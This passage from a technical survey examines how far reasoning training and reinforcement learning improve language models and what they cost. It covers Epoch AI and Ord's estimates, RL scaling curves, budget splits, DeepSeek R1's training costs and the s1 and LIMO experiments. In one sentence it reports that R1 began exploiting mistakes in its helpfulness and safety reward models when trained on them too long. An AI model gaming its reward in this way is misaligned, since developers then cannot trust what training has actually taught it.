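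Ho and Berg also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, depending on the benchmark and the length of reasoning, with a central value of about 10. They thought that the reasoning models they studied had probably taken less than 20 per cent more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

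Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" on or off, so Epoch AI could roughly divide the gain between two sources. With it off, the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet should come from training, and switching it on adds the benefit of longer reasoning. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

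The estimate has several of the weaknesses of the 2023 review. It relies on few models, Anthropic has not confirmed the assumed relationship between the two Claude versions, and the benchmarks consist mostly of questions with checkable answers. Still, the improvement extended beyond mathematics. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no gain. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at identifying where a photograph was taken, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer.

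### Longer answers and the cost of each use

Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain that Ho and Berg credit to training may come from longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it produced at several settings, and the points lay close to a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell slightly below the line. Ord treated the vertical gap between that score and the line as the benefit of reinforcement learning with answer length held fixed, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

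| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The exact shares are uncertain. Even the shortest answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were longer on average than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord had to extend the line beyond the observed points to compare them. A score also can't keep rising in a straight line as it nears 100 per cent. Ord reports that the longer answers still contribute more with an S-shaped curve instead, but he compares only one pair of models from one company.

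His main objection is that a developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over every customer, while longer answers add to the cost of every reply. On MATH, the answers were up to 30 times as long. As an invented example, suppose post-training costs $1 million and raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents. After about 3.4 million answers, the extra inference will have cost as much as the post-training. After a billion, it will have cost $290 million, which a comparison of training budgets would leave out.

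However, a larger pretrained model is also more expensive to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use the rule of thumb that a model's size, and so its cost per token, grows with the square root of its training compute. Ten times the pretraining compute would therefore make each token about 3.2 times as expensive. That is much less than 30 times, so Ord's objection still holds, but the fair comparison is with the running cost of the larger model, not the original small one.

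Ord's division also doesn't show that longer answers would have helped without the training. He acknowledges that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use longer reasoning productively. His charts don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning at 30 times its usual length. If it would have gained little from the extra tokens, then most of the 28 points on MATH required both the training and the inference compute. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that many of the most effective ways of using more compute per answer are learned in training. Tillman argues that the earliest reasoning models improved only up to the lengths they had practised, while some newer ones keep improving well beyond them. On this view, post-training produces the ability, and using it takes inference compute. Ord's figures are then a good guide to when the money is spent, but not to how much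 post-training matters.

Over longer periods, the extra cost seems to explain less of the progress than it does for the two Claude models. Gundlach and colleagues compared many models released up to November 2025 and measured how quickly scores improved when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed. About half the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, and the share was considerably smaller on AIME problems and software repair. Ord's figure for Mock AIME is much higher, at 92 per cent, probably because Ord holds the number of tokens fixed while Gundlach and colleagues hold the price fixed, and tokens became cheaper. They estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about 18 to 25 months. Customers who always want the best model don't get this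 saving, because the cost of running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year.

Some of that rise comes from giving models larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that cost should be measured against what a person would charge for the same work. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, it is still as competitive with human labour as before. The essay says that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data.

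The cost of inference also matters more the more answers someone needs. A company serving millions of customers has to care about a thirtyfold increase. But for someone who wants a model to solve one hard problem, including a dangerous one, even a very long answer costs almost nothing compared with pretraining a larger model.

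## Scaling experiments: how far reinforcement learning gains extend

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, while adding less than 20 per cent to training compute. That estimate covers the first round of reasoning training, and a laboratory planning its next model needs to know how much a second round would help. Researchers have tested this either by continuing reinforcement learning long after a low-compute run would have stopped, or by training many small models with different amounts of compute at each stage.

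### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on long runs. In most of them, a model of 8 billion parameters practised on about 53,000 mathematics problems, making 16 attempts at each, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. Every 100 steps the team tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

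S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the reinforcement learning compute used so far, and S(C) is the model's score, the share of its attempts at the held-back problems that succeed. S₀ is the score before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

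Suppose a model starts at 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60, and B is 2. At C_mid it scores 0.45. With three times that compute, it achieves 90 per cent of the possible gain and scores 0.57. With ten times, it achieves 99 per cent and scores 0.597. Going from three to ten times C_mid therefore more than triples the compute but raises the score by only 0.027.

The curve predicted the largest run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65 as they continued to 100,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. The team excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because scores rose quickly and almost linearly during that period. Gains per GPU-hour were therefore largest in about the first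 1.5 per cent of the largest run.

The table shows what happened when the team varied one choice at a time. (The loss is the formula that turns rewards into changes to the parameters.)

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base model (a mixture of experts) | Much higher | Passed the 8-billion model's score with a sixth of the compute |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
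| More problems in each training step | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | No clear gain |
| A newer loss (CISPO) instead of an older one (DAPO) | Much higher | Somewhat faster |
| Generating answers continuously instead of in batches | About the same | Much faster |
| How rewards are rescaled before training | About the same | About the same |

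The result for numerical precision shows that a performance ceiling can have little to do with the model's potential. Some chips generate answers while others do the training, and rounding causes the two groups to compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Using higher precision in the final layer reduced this difference. A developer who had stopped at 0.52 would have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning had reached its limit, when the cause was rounding error.

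Ceiling and speed are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a single recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to the older loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) groups the choices differently. It puts loss design under speed and lists data, model architecture and the quality of the automatic checker among the factors that can raise the ceiling.

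A short trial can lead developers to choose the wrong recipe. Small batches of problems gave better scores than larger ones early in training but worse scores later, which only a long run could reveal. The study as a whole used more than four times the compute of its largest run, so the price of that run again leaves out most of the cost of learning how to do it.

It is less certain how far the ceiling estimate can be trusted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to reinforcement learning runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. The plateau appears only late in training, later than most budgets allow, so a run of ordinary length can't show whether a ceiling is near. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' forecasts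 reached only two or three times beyond their data, on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Predicting the effect of ten or a hundred times more reinforcement learning requires extrapolating much further.

### What the base model contributes

The S-curve describes one base model at a time. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and post-training, using chess as the test case. Small chess models are good enough to be informative and cheap enough to train in large numbers. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, a chess website. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the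 solution and 0 otherwise.

From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues derived a joint law:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / 10^20)

C is again the reinforcement learning compute, in FLOP. The first term, f, is the score the model reaches after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and is higher when the pretraining loss is lower. The slope, g, is how many points each tenfold increase in C adds. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

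Better pretraining therefore raises both a model's score and the number of points it gains from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. In an invented example, a well-pretrained model scores 34 points at 10^18 FLOP of reinforcement learning and gains 8 points per tenfold increase, while a weaker model scores 30 and gains 5. With a hundred times more compute each, they would score 50 and 40, widening the gap from 4 points to 10. The weaker model would need another hundredfold increase to reach 50, assuming the trend continued that far. Under this law, post-training is a poor way to catch up with a rival that has a better base model and does just as much post-training.

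Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, almost all of it belonged in pretraining, because more reinforcement learning didn't make up for a weaker starting point. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20-million-parameter model. When the researchers also used the fitted law to choose the model size, the best share was about 20 per cent at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was best and 28 per cent at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model was best.

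These shares apply to a model's score on a single attempt. When only one of 16 attempts has to succeed, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Changes in the probabilities of individual moves suggest why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that started below 5 per cent, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

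The direction of these results probably carries over to language models, but the percentages don't. Chess needs only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world, and a computer can check every move. The largest compute budget in the fitted calculation was 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used. Adding tokens also brought the pretraining loss close to its floor much faster in chess than it does in language, which may make it worth giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute sooner. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models.

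In their one check on text, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical, and applied the same post-training to versions saved during pretraining. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. This supports both halves of the law for one model size and one subject, but they didn't measure the best split.

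Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) ran a second controlled test, this time entirely on language, in *EvoLM*. They trained more than 100 models, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through pretraining on general web text, further pretraining on mathematical text, SFT and reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems when a model answers each one 16 times and submits its most common answer.

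| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | SFT only, % | SFT and reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 14.2 | 22.5 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 16.1 | 25.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 26.4 | 34.8 |

For a small model that had already seen plenty of text, reinforcement learning was a much better use of compute than more pretraining. Quadrupling the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining from 80 to 320 billion tokens added 2 points, while reinforcement learning added 7. But the 4-billion-parameter model with 160 billion tokens scored 26.4 without reinforcement learning, slightly more than the best small model scored with it, and used only twice that model's pretraining compute. The gain from reinforcement learning also grew slightly with pretraining at both sizes, as the chess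 law would predict, though differences of a point or two could be noise. The 4-billion-parameter model's sudden jump between 80 and 160 billion tokens is also somewhat uncertain, because it is based on a single model at each point.

Adding mathematical text between general pretraining and post-training raised a fine-tuned model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 6 to 21 per cent. Without that text, reinforcement learning made the model worse on some measures than supervised fine-tuning alone. More reinforcement learning on the same 100,000 problems stopped helping after 8 to 16 passes. After four passes, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed began to fall, even as the share of correct attempts kept rising. Qi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made the models more confident in answers they could already produce. Their models were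 weak, and a model can stop learning from a limited set of problems before reinforcement learning reaches its limit, so the exact stopping point is a poor guide to frontier training.

### How much a single reward can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns. He compares how much information each kind of training supplies, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

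In pretraining, the model is given the correct next token at every step. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already predict much of the answer, which leaves about 3 bits to learn. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole answer. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token answer, and a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that produces a million tokens before its result is scored. On these figures, pretraining supplies between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning, although Ord's headline range is a more cautious 1,000 to 1,000,000.

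One bit per answer is the best case. Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* points out that the information in a reward depends on the pass rate, p, the chance that the model gets the answer right:

bits per answer = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, which it gets when it succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, it gets only 0.08 bits on average because failure is expected, whereas being shown the right answer would supply 6.6 bits. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches a model least when it is weakest, which may be why it helped so little in *EvoLM* for models that had seen no extra mathematical text.

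The number of bits in a training signal does not determine how useful they are. Ord acknowledges that much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of very little use, and that rewards for partial success could supply more than one bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits from a reward all concern the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. One good piece of evidence is that ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers does worse than reinforcement learning in practice, even though it supplies a signal at every token and should easily win if only the number of bits mattered. Noticeable gains from reinforcement learning can also appear within ten steps, far sooner than pretraining could achieve anything.

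The essay still accepts part of Ord's case. A few well-chosen bits of information can adjust a strong model but can't teach a language from scratch, so reinforcement learning works only when the base model is already close to succeeding. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will limit the breadth of improvement more than its depth, so models would keep improving at the tasks laboratories train them on, with fewer unplanned improvements on other tasks.

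*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to compare gains from reinforcement learning with gains from inference compute. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added roughly half as much to the score, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

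Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier studies estimated that matching one such step through inference takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, and so estimates that matching it through reinforcement learning takes a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

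That last figure multiplies two rough relationships, and even the first is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. It adds that better methods can change the slope, since ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as an older recipe in Khatri and colleagues' tests, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do with any amount of extra inference, so an exchange rate between the two leaves out some of its benefits. Ord's 10,000-fold figure is best read as a description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 on one kind of test.

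Ord's argument that reinforcement learning gains few bits of information per token does not by itself explain why its scaling curve would be flatter than pretraining's. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same effect at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but be just as steep. The curve is flatter only if efficiency falls as training goes on, which longer answers could cause. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so each tenfold increase in compute allows only about three times as many steps, and the slope halves. The trend towards longer tasks is therefore a better reason to expect poor returns than the low number of bits per token.

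### Dividing a budget between the stages

The economics are easiest to see with a simple model. Suppose a developer spends P on pretraining and R on reinforcement learning, and the improvement in the finished model is:

gain = a ln(P) + b ln(R)

Logarithms mean that each doubling of a stage's spending adds the same amount, which roughly matches the straight lines in the experiments. One more dollar of pretraining adds a/P to the gain, and one more dollar of reinforcement learning adds b/R. If the second figure is larger, the developer should move money into reinforcement learning, and the other way round if it is smaller. The best split is where the two are equal:

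a/P = b/R, so P : R = a : b

Reinforcement learning should get b/(a + b) of the budget, which is 25 per cent if a is 3 and b is 1. With a budget of $100 million, the developer then spends $75 million on pretraining and $25 million on reinforcement learning. Spending another $1 million on either stage adds 0.04 to the gain.

Suppose the developer starts with only 2 per cent of its budget in reinforcement learning. Another million spent there adds about 0.4, about 13 times as much as the 0.03 it would add in pretraining. Moving to the best split improves the model as much as raising the whole budget by 54 per cent with the shares unchanged. A laboratory in this position should shift money quickly, though each shift makes the next one less valuable. DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero was near this starting point, with reinforcement learning that used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining,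 according to Khatri and colleagues.

The same numbers show how a training stage can look very cheap without being unusually powerful. With pretraining at $98 million, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from $2 million to $20 million costs $18 million, while getting the same gain from pretraining would cost another $113 million. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the model by the same amount but costs $180 million, which is more than getting that gain from pretraining. In Ord's rough figures for the industry, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 9 per cent to total compute when it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when the two start out equal. In November 2025, Ord therefore expected cheap scaling to end after another ten- or hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning.

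In this model, reducing the efficiency of reinforcement learning by a constant factor doesn't change the best split of the budget. If a dollar of reinforcement learning bought only a ten-thousandth as much useful training, the gain would fall by b ln(10,000) however the developer divided the budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning would still be 25 per cent. The best split does depend on the slope, b. If longer answers halved b, the best share would fall from 25 to about 14 per cent.

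The model leaves out how the stages interact. In the chess experiments, pretraining also made later reinforcement learning more productive, so a developer who estimated the value of a from models with little post-training would set it too low. The model also gives the same best share for every budget, whereas Shen and colleagues found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget. Their pretraining runs were showing diminishing returns, which amounts to a falling value of a, while most of their reinforcement learning runs were still well below any ceiling.

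A ceiling has the opposite effect, because it makes b fall. On the S-curve, if s is the share of the possible gain that the model has already made:

b = B × (A − S₀) × s × (1 − s)

In the earlier example, where B is 2 and the possible gain is 30 points, b is 15 when the model has made half the gain. It drops to 5.4 at 90 per cent of the gain and 0.6 at 99 per cent. It is also 5.4 at 10 per cent, so a short trial can make reinforcement learning look worse than it is.

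Close to the ceiling, the optimal spending on reinforcement learning rises more slowly than the budget. When B is 2, it grows with the cube root of pretraining spending. A developer spending $75 million on pretraining and $25 million on reinforcement learning who then spent eight times as much on pretraining, or $600 million, would only double reinforcement learning spending to $50 million. Reinforcement learning's share of the total would fall from 25 to about 8 per cent.

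That calculation assumes a fixed ceiling, but developers can raise it by adding new kinds of task, fixing faults in the recipe or starting from a better base model. Khatri and colleagues' larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so once a model nears its ceiling, the best way to get more out of reinforcement learning may be to spend more on pretraining.

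## Experiments on small budgets and their dependence on the base model

The best-known evidence that post-training is cheap comes from early 2025. DeepSeek turned its V3 base model into R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1, in training runs that cost about $294,000. Two largely academic teams greatly improved their models' performance in competition mathematics with about a thousand examples each, and one finished training in 26 minutes. But all three teams started from a strong model that someone had already paid to develop, and the same methods improved weaker models much less.

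### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked each one. Each answer then received a score relative to its group, called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

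Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

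DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, although DeepSeek had given the model no examples of checking its work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned the model on readable examples of reasoning, then added a reward for staying in one language during the reinforcement learning that followed. DeepSeek's paper puts the number of these examples in the thousands, though some accounts give more than 100,000. The final round of reinforcement learning ran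 for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400, because longer training against them led the model to exploit their mistakes.

The table compares R1 with its base model and with V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base. (The base model's AIME score is from the start of R1-Zero's training.)

| Benchmark | Base model | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
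|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems), % | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), % | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software), % | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts), % | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

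R1's lead over V3 is largest in mathematics and programming puzzles, where a program can check the answer quickly. The gain in software repair was small, which DeepSeek attributes to slow tests that limited reinforcement learning on such tasks. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result, since R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after R1 was trained, while V3 solved 22 per cent.

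### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek published the cost of post-training R1 eight months after releasing the model, in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

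The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, so R1 added about 5.3 per cent to that total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. A developer without a base model would have needed to pay both.

The $294,000 also leaves out salaries, human annotation and earlier experiments. DeepSeek first tested its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using a different type of GPU whose hours aren't in the total. It also tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models without success, and abandoned an attempt to reward individual steps of reasoning. Nobody outside the company knows what this work cost. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at three other companies. At the same share, R1's research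 computing would have cost roughly $1.3 million to $3 million.

Failed runs use a lot of compute even when a team has a published recipe to follow. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours of successful RLVR for two Cantonese models and another 775 for failed attempts, which increased the compute used in that stage by 46 per cent. However, the 5 per cent ratio isn't necessarily too low, because it compares final runs with final runs, and the V3 figure also leaves out earlier research.

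### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 that covered 50 subjects and favoured long reasoning. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. That would cost about $17 at $2.49 per GPU-hour, the rental price quoted in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

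The team also made the model reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 800 solutions written by R1 and two other reasoning models. They don't give a training time, but each solution was at most 16,384 tokens long and the model saw each one 15 times. It therefore trained on fewer than 200 million tokens, while pretraining typically uses trillions.

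| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024, % | MATH-500, % | GPQA Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, tested by Muennighoff and colleagues | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Starting model, tested by Ye and colleagues | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The two teams' AIME scores for the same starting model differ by ten points, so small differences on this 30-problem test mean little. s1's improvement from 8 problems solved to 17 is still too large to dismiss as noise.

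Neither team seems to have taught its model much mathematics. Only 53.6 per cent of the answers in s1's training set were correct, but the model still improved, presumably because it was learning to work at length and check itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. Ye and colleagues argue the same for LIMO.

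The training was cheap partly because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain and post-train the starting model, and Google and DeepSeek had paid for the teacher models. Choosing the examples also took a lot of computing. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in four tries, and then had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each remaining problem 32 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that cruder ways of picking 1,000 examples lowered the AIME score by around 30 per cent, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

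A better teacher also helped. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team's next version replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe that version as the better model.

### Small budgets in 2026

These scores are now well behind the frontier; by early 2026 Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had reached 94.1 per cent on AIME 2025. Small projects have also advanced, and in some of them AI agents do the training. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The full 1,000 hours would cost about $2,500 at the H100 price above. The agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 produced a model that scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 21.7 per cent for an instruction-tuned model from NVIDIA.

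The comparison favours the agent because NVIDIA's model answered with its reasoning switched off. The agent had trained its model on long reasoning traces, and 19 per cent of that model's answers across all the tests reached a limit of 65,536 tokens. NVIDIA's model matched or beat every agent's model on eight of the 12 benchmarks. Post-training on a small budget again produced a large gain in mathematics but did not match a company's post-training on every benchmark.

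Agents that used more of their GPU budget didn't produce better models. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each. Across all ten agents, the correlation between GPU-hours and human ratings was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small. The choice of data and method evidently mattered more than the amount of compute, at least below 1,000 GPU-hours.

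Reinforcement learning can take up most of a small project's budget. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 327 GPU-hours for further pretraining, SFT and preference training combined, about a fifth of what its RLVR stage took. In the main part of that stage, generating answers took more than 80 per cent of the time. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and delayed everything else. The whole project, including failed attempts, took about 2,800 GPU-hours, or roughly $7,000 at the same price.

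Developers need far more computing power when they also add to a model's knowledge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for a model specialising in Indian languages, excluding discarded runs, retries and tests. Two-thirds of that went to further pretraining, mainly on 974 billion tokens of text, and only 1.4 per cent went to reinforcement learning.

### The same training on a weaker model

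*LIMO* provides the clearest test of how much the starting model matters. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models in the same way, using an early version of their training set with 817 examples. Both models had the same architecture and 32 billion parameters, but the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the newer model scored 57.1 per cent on AIME 2024 and the older one scored 10.0. On the easier MATH-500, the scores were 94.8 and 60.4. Some of that difference would have existed without the fine-tuning, but 817 examples couldn't make up for weaker pretraining.

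DeepSeek had similar trouble with reinforcement learning on small models. Guo and colleagues report that models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and that their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same team succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Reinforcement learning took it to 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's post-trained version. Mathematical pretraining probably made the difference, as it did in the *EvoLM* experiments. Qwen2-Math-7B also learned to reason better without having copied from a reasoning model, since Alibaba released it before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. This counters the suspicion that R1 was recovering reasoning it had indirectly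 copied from OpenAI's models, since DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining data contained web pages with answers written by those models.

Small models learn more from fine-tuning on a strong model's outputs than from reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6 per cent when fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning was also much cheaper, excluding the cost of training R1.

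In an earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that copying had much less effect. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had picked up its style and way of following instructions, with little improvement in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, and that a rival with an equally good base model can cheaply copy its product's behaviour.

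The success of s1 and LIMO two years later is compatible with this. Their starting model was far stronger, their examples contained the reasoning as well as the answer, and the tests closely resembled the training problems. The imitation study remains a warning about broad claims of parity, particularly when the evidence is a preference test. (Whether particular companies distilled their rivals' models without permission is a separate dispute.)

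### When random rewards work

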